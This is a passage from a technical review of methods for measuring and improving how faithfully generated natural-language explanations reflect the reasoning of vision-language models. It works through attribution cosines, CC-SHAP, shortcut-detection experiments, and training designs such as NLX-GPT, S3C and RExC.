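
$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\left[\text{val}(S \cup \{j\}) - \text{val}(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $\text{val}(S)$ is the output when the model receives only the parts in $S$. Suppose the probability of "tennis" is 0.1 with no input, 0.6 with only the word "sport", 0.5 with only the rackets and 0.9 with both. "Sport" adds 0.5 on its own and 0.4 when added to the rackets, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The value for the rackets is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The number of subsets doubles with each added part, so in practice researchers use a random sample of them.

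All three methods simplify what happens inside a network. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes explanations of language models in general as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations.

### The cosine between two attributions

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, built a two-module model that divides the photograph into at most 80 objects. Grad-CAM gives each object a score for its contribution to the answer and another for its contribution to the explanation. The measure of faithfulness is the cosine of the angle between these two lists of scores:

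$$S_f = \cos\left(g(s_a),\, g(\log p(e))\right), \qquad \cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In this formula, $s_a$ is the task model's score for its answer, $p(e)$ is the probability that the explainer gives to the explanation, and $g$ is Grad-CAM.

As an example with invented numbers, let the objects be the people, the net and the rackets. Their contributions to the answer are $(2, 2, 1)$ and their contributions to the explanation are $(0, 0, 5)$, since the explainer used only the rackets. Then

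$$\cos = \frac{2 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 5}{\sqrt{4 + 4 + 1}\,\sqrt{25}} = \frac{5}{3 \cdot 5} \approx 0.33$$

An explainer that relied on the people and the net, with contributions of $(1, 2, 0)$, would score 0.89. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change the score, which is useful because a whole sentence tends to receive larger attributions than a single answer.

Wu and Mooney's explainer had an average cosine of 0.38 when trained on a random half of the VQA-X rationales. A version trained with a direct reward for a higher cosine reached 0.56, so the reward itself accounts for part of that gain.

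They therefore also used a different attribution method, LIME, which hides random objects and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the answer. LIME gives each object $i$ a weight $w_i$. The score measures how closely the influential objects resemble the objects $\mathcal{L}$ that nouns in the explanation refer to:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i |w_i| \max_{j \in \mathcal{L}} \cos(v_i, v_j)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

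Here $v_i$ is the list of visual features for object $i$. When LIME could pick two objects, the score rose from 0.60 for the ordinary explainer to 0.71 for the specially trained one. An advantage of the LIME score is that it considers what the explanation mentions, but it works only for a system that links its nouns to objects. Different objects can also have similar features, so it's hard to say how good 0.71 is.

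Wu and Mooney also calculated the cosine for the human rationales in their training set. About 30% of these could not be traced to the objects that contributed most to the model's answer. This roughly indicates how often annotators' reasons differ from a model's, although in some of these cases the explainer may have failed to connect the annotator's words with the right objects.

### An experiment with e-UG

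Ambsdorf extended the cosine to the text of the question and called the result Attribution-Similarity. For e-UG, he calculates it as follows.

1. Integrated gradients trace the score for the answer back to the image regions and words that UNITER, the task model, received.
2. They do the same for each piece of text that GPT-2, the explainer, generates, and Ambsdorf adds up the attributions for the whole explanation.
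3. UNITER and GPT-2 divide rare words into pieces differently, so he combines the pieces of each word before comparing.
4. He takes one cosine for the image and one for the text, rescales both to run from 0 to 1, and averages them.

With $r_a$ and $r_e$ as the attributions for the answer and the explanation, the combined score is

$$S_F = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1 + \cos(r_a^{\text{text}}, r_e^{\text{text}})}{2} + \frac{1 + \cos(r_a^{\text{image}}, r_e^{\text{image}})}{2}\right]$$

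A score of 0.5 on this scale corresponds to a cosine of zero, which means the two attributions are unrelated rather than in partial agreement.

Ambsdorf predicted that removing the redundant question and answer from GPT-2's input would make it rely on UNITER's features and so raise the similarity, and that removing the features instead would give the lowest similarity. The text-generation metrics had shown almost no difference between these versions.

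| What the explainer receives | e-SNLI-VE, text | e-SNLI-VE, image | VQA-X, text | VQA-X, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer (full e-UG) | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.637 | 0.521 |
| Features and answer | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.547 | 0.414 |
| Features and question | 0.586 | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.562 |
| Features only | 0.646 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.546 |
| Question and answer only | 0.450 | – | 0.599 | – |

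The prediction held for the text of e-SNLI-VE. Removing either redundant input raised the similarity, removing both raised it further, and the version without features scored lowest. Converted back to cosines, the scores rose from 0.05 for the full e-UG to 0.29 for the version with only features, a clear improvement but still a weak match. For the image, the scores stayed at about 0.5 regardless of which inputs the explainer received.

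The prediction failed on VQA-X. The unmodified e-UG had the highest text score and the highest combined score (0.579). The version without any features had the second-highest text score, ahead of all three versions that had to rely on the features more. Its high score is a bigger problem for the measure than the failed prediction, because this explainer had no information about how UNITER had reached its answer. Perhaps almost any network that processes "What sport are they playing?" depends heavily on the word "sport", so two networks can depend on the same words even when neither has any information about the other.

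#### Why VQA-X may have behaved differently

Ambsdorf suggests that VQA-X, with its thousands of possible answers, may be too small for GPT-2 to learn to recover the question from UNITER's features. If so, removing the extra copy of the question or statement that GPT-2 receives directly could help only on e-SNLI-VE. He also measured how much the full e-UG relied on this copy and how much it relied on the text as processed by UNITER. On e-SNLI-VE, it relied mainly on the extra copy. On VQA-X, it relied more on the question as processed by UNITER, and the extra copy's contribution was negative on average.

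He offers two explanations for the image scores on e-SNLI-VE. The image contributed little to the outputs, so its attributions may be mostly noise, which would explain why the individual scores form a bell curve around 0.5. Or the features may preserve nearly everything in the image, so the answer and the explanation could depend on different parts of it.

GPT-2's memorised associations also add noise. For a photograph of a snowboarder, the attributions for the answer and the explanation matched almost perfectly (0.97 for the image and 0.99 for the text). The explanation mentioned snow, although neither attribution gave significant weight to the surroundings. GPT-2 had probably learned that snowboards and snow go together. Ambsdorf concludes that the measure may be better at confirming that an explainer is faithful than at ranking unfaithful ones. That may be true, but it's hard to check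 without an explainer already known to be faithful.

These explanations came after the result, and he trained each version only once. The standard deviation of scores across individual VQA-X items was also about half the mean. I would not read much into differences of a few hundredths.

### Removing what mattered to the explanation

Ambsdorf's other two measures check whether the parts of the input that mattered to the explanation also mattered to the answer. He adapted them from a benchmark for methods that explain a prediction by highlighting words. Let $r_k$ be the $k$% of the input that contributed most to the explanation, and let $p(a \mid x)$ be the task model's probability for its answer. He uses five values of $k$ (1, 5, 10, 20 and 50) and averages over them:

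$$\text{NLE-Comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_k \left[p(a \mid x) - p(a \mid x \setminus r_k)\right]$$

$$\text{NLE-Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_k \left[p(a \mid x) - p(a \mid r_k)\right]$$

Comprehensiveness should be high because removing the explanation's evidence should make the answer less likely. Sufficiency should be low because that evidence alone should be enough to produce the answer.

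Suppose, with invented numbers and a single value of $k$, that the probability of "tennis" is 0.90, and that it falls to 0.80 without the rackets and to 0.85 with only the rackets. Sufficiency is then 0.05, which is good, but comprehensiveness is only 0.10. Together, these scores show something a single cosine could not: the rackets were enough for the answer, but so was something else that the explainer didn't use, such as the net.

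In the experiment, however, the explainer without UNITER's features had the best (lowest) text sufficiency on both datasets. It scored 0.129 on VQA-X and 0.097 on e-SNLI-VE, compared with 0.221 and 0.184 for the full e-UG. The full e-UG had the highest comprehensiveness on VQA-X for both text and image. Neither result fits the prediction that removing redundant inputs would help and removing the features would hurt.

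Ambsdorf had also expected his three measures to agree, but on individual items the correlations between them were all below 0.2 in absolute value. On e-SNLI-VE, the correlation between text comprehensiveness and text sufficiency was 0.007. These two can differ for good reasons, as in the example. But when measures of the same property are almost unrelated, at most one of them can be a good measure of it, and we can't tell from these data which one, if any, is.

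Removing parts of the input can also make it quite unlike the task model's training data. Ambsdorf replaced words with a padding symbol and image features with zeros, and the model's confidence may have fallen because these inputs were unfamiliar, whether or not the missing part was important.

### Noise and retraining

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, devised two tests for text-only joint models. They warned that a large network could learn to produce correct answers and human-like rationales equally well without sharing information between the two, so they looked for properties that any faithful joint model should have.

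Both tests score the quality of a rationale with a form of simulatability, namely how much it improves a classifier's accuracy at predicting the correct answer:

$$Q = \text{Acc}(\text{question and rationale}) - \text{Acc}(\text{question only})$$

The robustness equivalence test adds increasing amounts of random noise to the model's input. If the explanation is tied to the answer, the two should become unreliable at about the same level of noise. If the answers stayed correct at noise levels that made the explanations unreliable, the model would have to be producing them in different ways.

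Feature-importance agreement removes the input features that mattered most to one output and measures the damage to the other. The researchers removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the features, for example, and then trained a new model on what was left, which avoids the problem of strange inputs. If $r_e$ are the most important features for the rationale and $r_a$ those for the answer, both of these drops should be substantial:

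$$\Delta_{\text{answer}} = \text{Acc}(x) - \text{Acc}(x \setminus r_e), \qquad \Delta_{\text{rationale}} = Q(x) - Q(x \setminus r_a)$$

The models, based on the language model T5, did well on both tests. Parcalabescu and Frank find this surprising and suggest that the thresholds for "similar" may have been too loose. The quality score, $Q$, is also a weak measure. Even without noise, it was −0.86 points on e-SNLI and about −6 on common-sense questions, so the classifier did slightly worse with the generated rationales than without them. Starting below zero leaves little room to detect further damage. $Q$ also relies on the correct answers instead of the model's own.

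Passing the noise test is weak evidence because enough noise makes a question unreadable for any network, so even two completely separate networks could fail at about the same point.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank compare Shapley values instead of gradients. Their measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edited inputs and no judgment of what the explanation means. For each generated word $t$, they convert the Shapley values of the input words into shares, and then average the shares over all $T$ generated words:

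$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t$$

CC-SHAP is the cosine between the shares for the answer and the shares for the explanation, so it runs from −1 to 1. The conversion into shares makes every generated word count equally, whereas in Ambsdorf's version words with large attributions count for more. Equal weights prevent a single word from dominating the result, but they give "the" and "is" as much influence as "racket".

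On e-SNLI, the chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral had CC-SHAP scores between 0.13 and 0.18 when they explained an answer they had already given, while the versions without chat training scored between −0.11 and −0.08. The Falcon models didn't follow this pattern. Even the best of these scores are low, but nobody knows what a faithful model would score. Parcalabescu and Frank later applied CC-SHAP to vision-language models.

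CC-SHAP can distinguish between models where simpler tests fail. GPT-2's output hardly changes when its input is edited, so tests based on edits often gave it a score of 0% or 100%. But CC-SHAP is slow, taking around four minutes per example.

When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests, CC-SHAP changed very little from run to run, even though the models wrote different explanations each time. They count this stability as an advantage, but it is also a reason for concern, because two explanations that give different reasons should not be equally faithful to the same answer.

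### What a match can and cannot show

None of the cosine measures based on attributions alone uses the meaning of the explanation. In one example from Ambsdorf's thesis, the statement to be judged was about people making pies. The full e-UG explained that the men "cannot be making pies" while working on a construction project, and got a combined score of 0.25. The version that didn't receive the answer as text wrote nearly the same sentence about people working on a roof and scored 0.93. Both scores could in principle be right, since faithfulness concerns how a model reached its answer and the two versions are different models. But neither score helps a reader much in deciding whether to believe the explanation.

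Two computations can also depend on the same input and do different things with it. Ambsdorf gives the example of two functions that each take a pair of numbers. One returns the second number, while the other returns 1 if the second number is nonzero and −1 if it is zero. Both depend entirely on the second number, so their attributions match perfectly. He accepts that matching attributions don't prove faithfulness in general, but argues that for a task as complex as visual question answering, it is not obvious how an unfaithful explainer could match the task model's attributions over a large dataset.

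There is in fact a simple way. Suppose an explainer depends on the image only through the task model's score $s$ for its answer, and then writes whatever people usually write for that answer. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \log p(e)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \log p(e)}{\partial s} \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

The first factor is the same for every part of the input, so the gradients for the explanation are a multiple of the gradients for the answer. When that multiple is positive, the cosine between them is exactly 1. This explainer therefore gets a perfect score on a gradient-based measure, even though its only information is the answer, "tennis".

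e-UG itself escapes this problem in part, since gradients can't pass through an answer that GPT-2 receives as text. But the version with features only can read the answer off the features. Some of its higher score on e-SNLI-VE might come from GPT-2 extracting the label and choosing a template to suit it, which is the very shortcut that the measure should expose.

An explanation may be faithful even if its attributions don't match the answer's. Suppose an explainer always names the object that contributed most to the answer. If the net contributed 3 to "tennis" and the rackets 2, it correctly writes "because there is a net". More evidence of rackets would have made this sentence less likely, so the attributions for the explanation could be 1 for the net and −1 for the rackets. The cosine between $(3, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$ is only 0.20, although the explanation is accurate. A low score is a reason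 to look more closely at an explainer, but it doesn't prove that the explainer is unfaithful.

### Can attributions reveal a shortcut?

All of these measures depend on the attributions being accurate. Researchers can rarely check this because they don't know how a network reached its answer. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training two models whose reasoning they could largely control.

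Both models have the same architecture and answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid, such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. One model's training grids also contain red squares that are not to the left of the circle, so it has to learn the spatial relation. In the other model's training grids, every red square is to the left of the circle, so it can always get the right answer by counting all the red squares and ignoring the words "left of".

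The second model did learn the shortcut. It answered every question correctly on the kind of grid it was trained on, but only 49% of questions on the other kind. On sparse grids, its accuracy fell to 8% when it had to count objects in relation to two reference objects, but stayed at 100% on questions without a spatial relation.

Belsare and colleagues then applied several attribution methods to both models. Three produce heatmaps, and two give a single number for how much the image and the text interact.

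| Method | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MultiViz | Heatmap | About 44% of the attribution on the relevant objects for both models, with very little overlap with the objects' outlines |
| MultiSHAP | Heatmap | 62% on the relevant objects for the spatial model, 69% for the shortcut model |
| DIME | Heatmap | Attribution spread widely over the grid for both models |
| EMAP | One number | About 60% interaction for the shortcut model |
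| InterSHAP | One number | Interaction falls from 0.92 to 0.63 as spatial questions get harder |

Belsare and colleagues conclude that these methods are "dangerously blind" to such shortcuts. Some of their criticisms seem unfair to me. On the shortcut model's own grids, the red squares it counts are also the correct ones, so an accurate heatmap should highlight them, and MultiSHAP's 69% may not be an error. They also criticise MultiSHAP for highlighting red squares on the wrong side of the circle when it explains the spatial model. But that model has to check where each of these squares is before leaving it out, and moving one to the left would change the answer. EMAP's result is defensible too, since counting red squares requires both the image and the question.

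The practical conclusion is better supported. Someone who saw only these heatmaps and numbers would have trouble telling which model had learned "left of". If an explainer generated "because there are two red squares to the left of the blue circle" for both models, a comparison of attributions could easily give both the same score, even though the explanation is false for one of them.

The evidence is indirect, because the study didn't test Grad-CAM or integrated gradients by themselves and involved no explanations in words. Simple grids are also very different from photographs, but they ought to be easier, so it's not encouraging that the methods struggled with them.

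### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, and they include CC-SHAP in this objection. They consider it a step closer to the model's workings because Shapley values show how the outputs depend on the inputs, but the calculation never uses the network's parameters directly. A deceptive model could be consistent on purpose, and contradictory outputs could still come from the same parameters.

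Examining a model's parameters wouldn't settle whether its explanation is faithful, because nobody has established how much the computations for the answer and the explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful. Existing tests also give conflicting results. One version of LLaMA 2 passed from 1% to 65% of the e-SNLI items, depending on the test.

Many explanations are claims about the input, and outsiders can check those. "Because they are holding tennis rackets" implies that the rackets made a difference to the answer. If the model still answers "tennis" after the rackets are removed from the image, but changes its answer when the net is removed, the explanation is misleading, whichever parameters produced it. Similarly, a doctor who asks whether a classifier relied on a lung opacity wants to know whether the opacity made a difference to the output. For such claims, careful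 experiments on inputs and outputs measure part of faithfulness. They are less useful for claims about intermediate steps, such as that the model first recognised a man as sad and then inferred that sadness was why he was drinking.

This reply is a stronger defence of tests that change the evidence an explanation cites than of Attribution-Similarity or CC-SHAP, which never use what the explanation claims. Those two measures need calibration on models whose reasons are known. Belsare and colleagues suggest extending their approach to explanations in words. One could train one model to recognise tennis by the net and another by the rackets, then pair each model with an accurate explanation and with the other model's explanation. A useful measure should score the accurate explanation higher for both models.

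## Tying the explanation to the answer while still training on human rationales

Ambsdorf tried to make e-UG more faithful by removing redundant text from its explainer's input. Other researchers have changed the order in which a system generates its outputs, the rationales it learns from, or its training objective. Their systems still learn to imitate human rationales, so each design needs some other way to make the explainer report how the model reached its answer.

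### One sequence for the answer and the explanation

NLX-GPT uses the same model to generate the answer and the explanation, with no separate task model. An image encoder taken from CLIP turns the photograph into features, and a small version of GPT-2 continues the question with an answer, the word "because" and an explanation. Sammani and colleagues argue that earlier systems kept the task model and the explainer "completely independent". They say their design makes the explanation "intrinsic" and connects it to the reasoning behind the answer. Their criticism of earlier systems is fair for RVT but not for e-UG, whose explainer receives the task model's features.

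NLX-GPT is faster and smaller than e-UG, taking about 55 milliseconds per item instead of 929 and using 182 million parameters instead of 277 million. Its accuracy on VQA-X is 83.1%, against 80.5% for e-UG, although Sammani and colleagues accepted any answer that an annotator had given, which is more lenient than the usual score. On e-SNLI-VE it is less accurate than e-UG (73.9% against 79.5%).

The claim about reasoning is harder to support. NLX-GPT generates text from left to right, and each word depends only on what came before it. The probability of an answer $a$ and an explanation $e$ is therefore

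$$p(a, e \mid V, L) = p(a \mid V, L)\; p(e \mid V, L, a)$$

NLX-GPT generates the answer before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. The same is true of a two-module model. Unlike a two-module model, though, NLX-GPT uses the same parameters for the answer and the explanation, and it still has access to the internal states that produced the answer when it writes the explanation.

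A joint model can base its answer and its explanation on different features. Wiegreffe and colleagues quote the WT5 paper's warning that its text-only joint model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

NLX-GPT's advertised ability to explain another model's answer, which a user appends to the question, also counts against the claim. NLX-GPT did none of the reasoning behind that answer, so it evidently doesn't need its own reasoning to write an explanation. It might still use its own reasoning when it produces the answer itself. One test would be to make it explain answers it had considered unlikely and see whether those explanations were less fluent or specific. Sammani and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

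They do report cases in which the answer was wrong and the explanation correct, or the reverse. When asked whether it was raining, NLX-GPT answered "no because the ground is wet and the sky is grey". When asked whether it was daytime, it answered "yes because the man is standing in front of a kitchen stove". They suspected that the loss gave the answer too little weight, since it treats the answer as one or two words among many. But increasing that weight didn't help, and neither did the other solutions they tried.

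There is no direct evidence that joint generation made explanations of images more faithful. Text-only joint models did well on the noise and retraining tests from Wiegreffe and colleagues, but those tests are easy to pass.

### Explaining before answering

If the explanation comes first, it can influence the answer. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues trained an explainer to write an explanation from the two sentences without knowing the label. A separate task model then received only the explanation and predicted the label. With $x$ as the input,

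$$e = f(x), \qquad a = g(e)$$

In this design, information from the input can reach the answer only through the explanation. Of the designs discussed here, only this one guarantees that two inputs with the same explanation get the same answer.

On e-SNLI, explaining before answering lowered accuracy slightly, from 83.96% for the version that answers first to 81.59%, or 81.71% with an attention mechanism. (Ambsdorf gives the loss as about 0.25 points, but that number is a standard deviation in the original paper.) It also improved the explanations. Camburu and colleagues graded the first hundred test items by hand and found that 34.68% of the explanations were correct for the version that answers first, 49.8% for the one that explains first, and 64.27% for the one that explains first with attention. This comparison is biased towards explaining first, because they chose the settings of the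 answer-first version for label accuracy alone.

They also had a reason to expect explanations to discourage shortcuts. A network that received only the second sentence got 66 of the first 100 labels right, but only about 7 of the explanations. A system that has to explain first can't do well by guessing from one sentence, as long as the label depends on what the explanation means.

#### A harder dataset

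e-SNLI suits this design unusually well, because its explanations nearly always reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues could predict the label from a human explanation alone with 96.83% accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated the experiment with T5 models and added CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions with three answer options in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale says that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The task model receives this sentence and the options, but not the question.

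The table shows how accurately task models chose the correct answer from different inputs.

| What the task model receives | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and human rationale | 98.72% | 90.42% | 80.84% |
| Human rationale only | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Explanation from a joint model only | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Explanation written before any answer | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |

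The last row is the accuracy of the full explain-first system. On CoS-E 1.11, hiding the question lowers accuracy by 12 points even with human rationales. Replacing those rationales with generated ones lowers it by another 23. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a joint model with half as many parameters was more accurate than the explain-first system.

The difference between the last two rows suggests why. Explanations carry more information about the correct answer when the network that writes them also learns to predict answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that an explainer must implicitly choose an answer before it can justify one, but an explain-first system never trains it to do so.

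#### How the explanation arose

If their argument is right, explaining first may only move the problem to the explainer, which could infer the label from a shortcut and write a sentence to match. The task model would then recover the label from that sentence. Suppose the explainer writes "they are holding tennis rackets" because the question contains the word "sport", and the task model answers "tennis" because the explanation contains the word "tennis". The explanation caused the answer, but a user would wrongly conclude that the system had relied on the rackets.

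The task model may not use the meaning of the explanation either, since the templates in e-SNLI can reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" could correctly explain either an entailment or a contradiction, depending on the input. A task model that receives only this sentence has to guess the label from how annotators usually phrase their explanations.

So the guarantee covers only the step from the explanation to the answer. It is still useful because an auditor can edit the explanation and see how the answer changes, which is impossible when the model gives the answer first.

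### Choosing which rationales to learn from

Wu and Mooney kept the same order but changed the training data. They trained a task model on the large VQA dataset, then froze it so that training the explainer could not change its answers. They trained the explainer only on VQA-X human rationales that seemed to match the task model's evidence.

For each rationale $e$, they calculated the cosine similarity $S_f$ between the Grad-CAM scores for the answer and those for the rationale, and discarded the rationale if $S_f$ was below 0.3. In their example, the task model answers a question about a surfing photograph by relying mainly on the surfer, so the explainer learns from a rationale whose evidence is the surfer but not from one whose evidence is mainly the waves. They also discarded every rationale for a question that the task model had answered incorrectly, since VQA-X rationales justify only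 correct answers. About 15,000 of the 29,000 rationales remained.

This changes what the explainer learns to imitate. Ordinary training has the same target, $p^*(e \mid V, L, a^*)$, for every task model. After filtering, the target is roughly

$$p_{\text{filtered}}(e) \propto p^*(e \mid V, L, a^*) \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[S_f(e) \geq 0.3\right]$$

and $S_f$ depends on the task model. Two task models that answer "tennis" for different reasons could now produce different training sets.

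However, the filter can only keep or remove reasons annotators gave. If a task model relies on something nobody mentioned, filtering removes the misleading rationales without supplying an accurate one. The filter also covers only objects in the image, so it can't detect reliance on the word "sport". The threshold of 0.3 is also low. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a rationale about rackets would pass because its cosine with the answer was 0.33, even though the answer depended mostly on the people and the net.

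Wu and Mooney therefore added the mismatch to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_E + \mathcal{L}_s + (1 - S_f)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_s$ trains a component that determines whether each word should come from the image or from the preceding text. The racket rationale would add 0.67 to this loss, which pushes the explainer to rely more on the people and the net while generating that rationale, but the words it learns would still be about rackets.

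| Training on about 15,000 rationales | Grad-CAM cosine | LIME score | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.38 | 0.60 | 24.1 | 83.4 |
| Filtered | 0.45 | 0.65 | 24.7 | 85.1 |
| Filtered, with the mismatch in the loss | 0.56 | 0.71 | 25.1 | 86.7 |

The filter and the mismatch term both act directly on the cosine, so the LIME score is better evidence that they helped. Text quality drops little. An explainer trained on all 29,000 rationales without the filter had a slightly lower BLEU-4 score (24.4) and a slightly higher CIDEr score (88.8).

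If an explainer depends on the image only through the task model's score for its answer, the cosine is already perfect, so the mismatch term can't correct the explainer.

#### An attempt to reproduce the method

Wu and Mooney did not publish their code, so Kayser and colleagues rebuilt the system for their benchmark, where it appears as FME. They found that the mismatch term did not improve performance, and they considered the filter too difficult to reproduce from the paper's description. Wu and Mooney write that they multiply the threshold by $\max(0.02\,it, 1)$, where $it$ is presumably the number of iterations, to help the untrained explainer get started. But this factor never falls below 1, so it can't make the filter more lenient at the beginning, as a minimum would.

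Ambsdorf reports that Kayser and colleagues failed to reproduce gains in both task performance and explanation performance. However, the original paper reports no gain in task performance, and one was hardly possible because the task model was frozen. Kayser and colleagues' result casts doubt on the improvement in text quality, but it doesn't test the main claim because they didn't measure faithfulness. The version of FME in their benchmark omits both the filter and the mismatch term, so its low ratings are not evidence against either.

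### Rewarding explanations that lead to the answer

Another approach rewards an explanation for making the correct answer more likely. *S3C* (Suo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does this with a joint model, again built from a CLIP image encoder and GPT-2. For each training question, the method works as follows.

1. The model receives the image and the question, followed by "the answer is". Its probability for the correct answer $A$ is the base score, $p^b(A)$.
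2. The same image and question, followed by "the reason is", lead the model to generate two candidate explanations.
3. The model receives the image and question again, now with one of the candidates $r_k$ added, and gives the correct answer a new probability, $p^r_k(A)$.
4. The reward is the increase, $p^r_k(A) - p^b(A)$. Training makes explanations with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

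Written as a gradient, with $K$ candidates, the update is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p^r_k(A) - p^b(A)\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r_k)$$

The calculation needs a correct answer but no human rationale, so Suo and colleagues could add about 90,000 questions from VQA and 14,000 from another dataset, OK-VQA, to the ones with rationales. For the questions with rationales, they also kept the usual explanation error. The finished model generates its explanation first, then answers from the image, the question and the explanation.

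| Version, on VQA-X | Accuracy | CIDEr | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 80.1% | – | – |
| Trained on answers and human rationales | 82.2% | 109.1 | – |
| With the reward | 83.7% | 112.1 | 75.9 |
| With the reward and the extra questions | 85.6% | 116.7 | 79.2 |

Raters in the same study gave NLX-GPT 73.7. On A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that need more background knowledge, the full version was more accurate than NLX-GPT (33.5% against 28.7%) and was also rated higher (54.7 against 46.9). The method needs more computation during training but does not reduce accuracy. It also removed some of the contradictions. When asked whether a surfer was in a swimming pool, NLX-GPT answered "yes" because "he is on a surfboard", while the new model answered "no" because "he is surfing in the ocean".

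None of this shows that the explanations became more faithful, although Suo and colleagues present the human ratings as a measure of faithfulness.

#### Leaked answers

The easiest way to make an answer more likely is to state it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "cake" a probability of 0.50 when asked what is on the table. "It has icing and candles" raises this to 0.80, for a reward of 0.30. "There is cake on the table" gives no reason for the answer, but it raises the probability to 0.98, for a larger reward of 0.48.

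On questions with human rationales, the explanation error limits this tendency as long as the annotators gave real reasons, but nothing limits it on the extra questions. Suo and colleagues don't report a leakage check, and at least two of their six published examples come close to restating the answer. In one, the generated explanation for why a place is a bar is "the men are sitting at a bar with drinks in front of them". In the other, the explanation for why an animal isn't looking at the camera is "it is looking away from the camera". Six selected examples can't show whether the reward made such restatements more common, but a measure like Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted simulatability could.

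The reward is also weak on easy questions. If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, even a perfect explanation can earn only 0.05. Unlike in the explain-first systems for text, the model still sees the image and the question when it answers, so it can ignore its own explanation. Swapping in explanations from other items and counting how many answers change would show how often it ignores them.

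### Selecting evidence and background knowledge

*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) introduces RExC, which adds two steps before the explanation. RExC first selects a few parts of the input, which can be words or image regions. A network that serves as the knowledge source then generates common-sense statements about those parts. RExC selects the relevant statements, writes an explanation based on them, and predicts the answer.

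When asked where two people in a film still are, the system selects the statements that a hospital room has hospital beds and that a hospital has nurses. It answers that they are in a hospital room and explains that there are hospital beds and nurses in the room. Nobody labels the correct image regions or statements. The system learns to select them by training on the answers and human rationales, with a penalty for selecting too many.

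| Version | Accuracy, e-SNLI-VE | Accuracy, VCR | Rating, e-SNLI-VE | Rating, VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 79.5% | 69.8% | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| RExC without selected evidence or knowledge | 79.4% | 69.8% | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Full RExC | 80.8% | 79.5% | 81.8 | 80.9 |

RExC is more accurate than e-UG and its explanations are more convincing, but it needs a suitable knowledge source. When Majumder and colleagues replaced the generated statements with ones retrieved from a database, the ratings fell by about three points.

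They also tested faithfulness. When they hid the selected parts of the input and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points on e-SNLI-VE and 33 on VCR, compared with 13 and 14 when they hid randomly chosen parts. When they kept only the selected parts, accuracy fell by 10 and 13 points. This is good evidence that the selected parts matter to the answer, and a user can look at them directly.

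The results for the knowledge statements are harder to interpret. Removing the selected statements reportedly lowered accuracy on e-SNLI-VE by 27 points, yet the version with no selected evidence or knowledge was only 1.4 points worse than the full system. Perhaps the remaining statements misled the model. Since a model can do nearly as well without the knowledge, the large drop doesn't show that the task requires it.

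The evidence of faithfulness is weakest for the explanation sentence itself. RExC passed the noise and feature-importance tests from Wiegreffe and colleagues, but Majumder and colleagues describe these only as necessary conditions. The answer predictor receives the explanation's final internal representation instead of its words, and that representation can contain information the sentence doesn't express. The predictor also receives a representation of the whole input, so it can produce an answer without using the explanation.

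### The designs compared

| Design | What it guarantees | Cost | Evidence that faithfulness rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation in one sequence (NLX-GPT) | The explanation has access to the states behind the answer, but need not use them | Lower accuracy than e-UG on e-SNLI-VE | None for images; easy tests on text-only models |
| Explanation first, answer from the explanation alone | The answer depends on the input only through the explanation | About 2 points of accuracy on e-SNLI; accuracy of only 45% to 53% on CoS-E | Certain for the last step; none for how the explanation arose |
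| Filtering human rationales | The explainer learns only from rationales that pass an approximate test of matching evidence | About half the training rationales | Cosine from 0.38 to 0.45; LIME score from 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Adding the mismatch to the loss | Nothing | Extra computation in training | Cosine from 0.45 to 0.56, partly automatic; LIME score from 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Reward for leading to the answer (S3C) | Nothing, since the model can ignore its explanation | Extra computation in training; may reward leaked answers | None; only better accuracy, text scores and ratings |
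| Selecting evidence and knowledge first (RExC) | Nothing about the sentence, since the answer can bypass it | A more complex system and a suitable knowledge source | Good for the selected input; only necessary conditions for the sentence |

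## Generating explanations without a human rationale for every example

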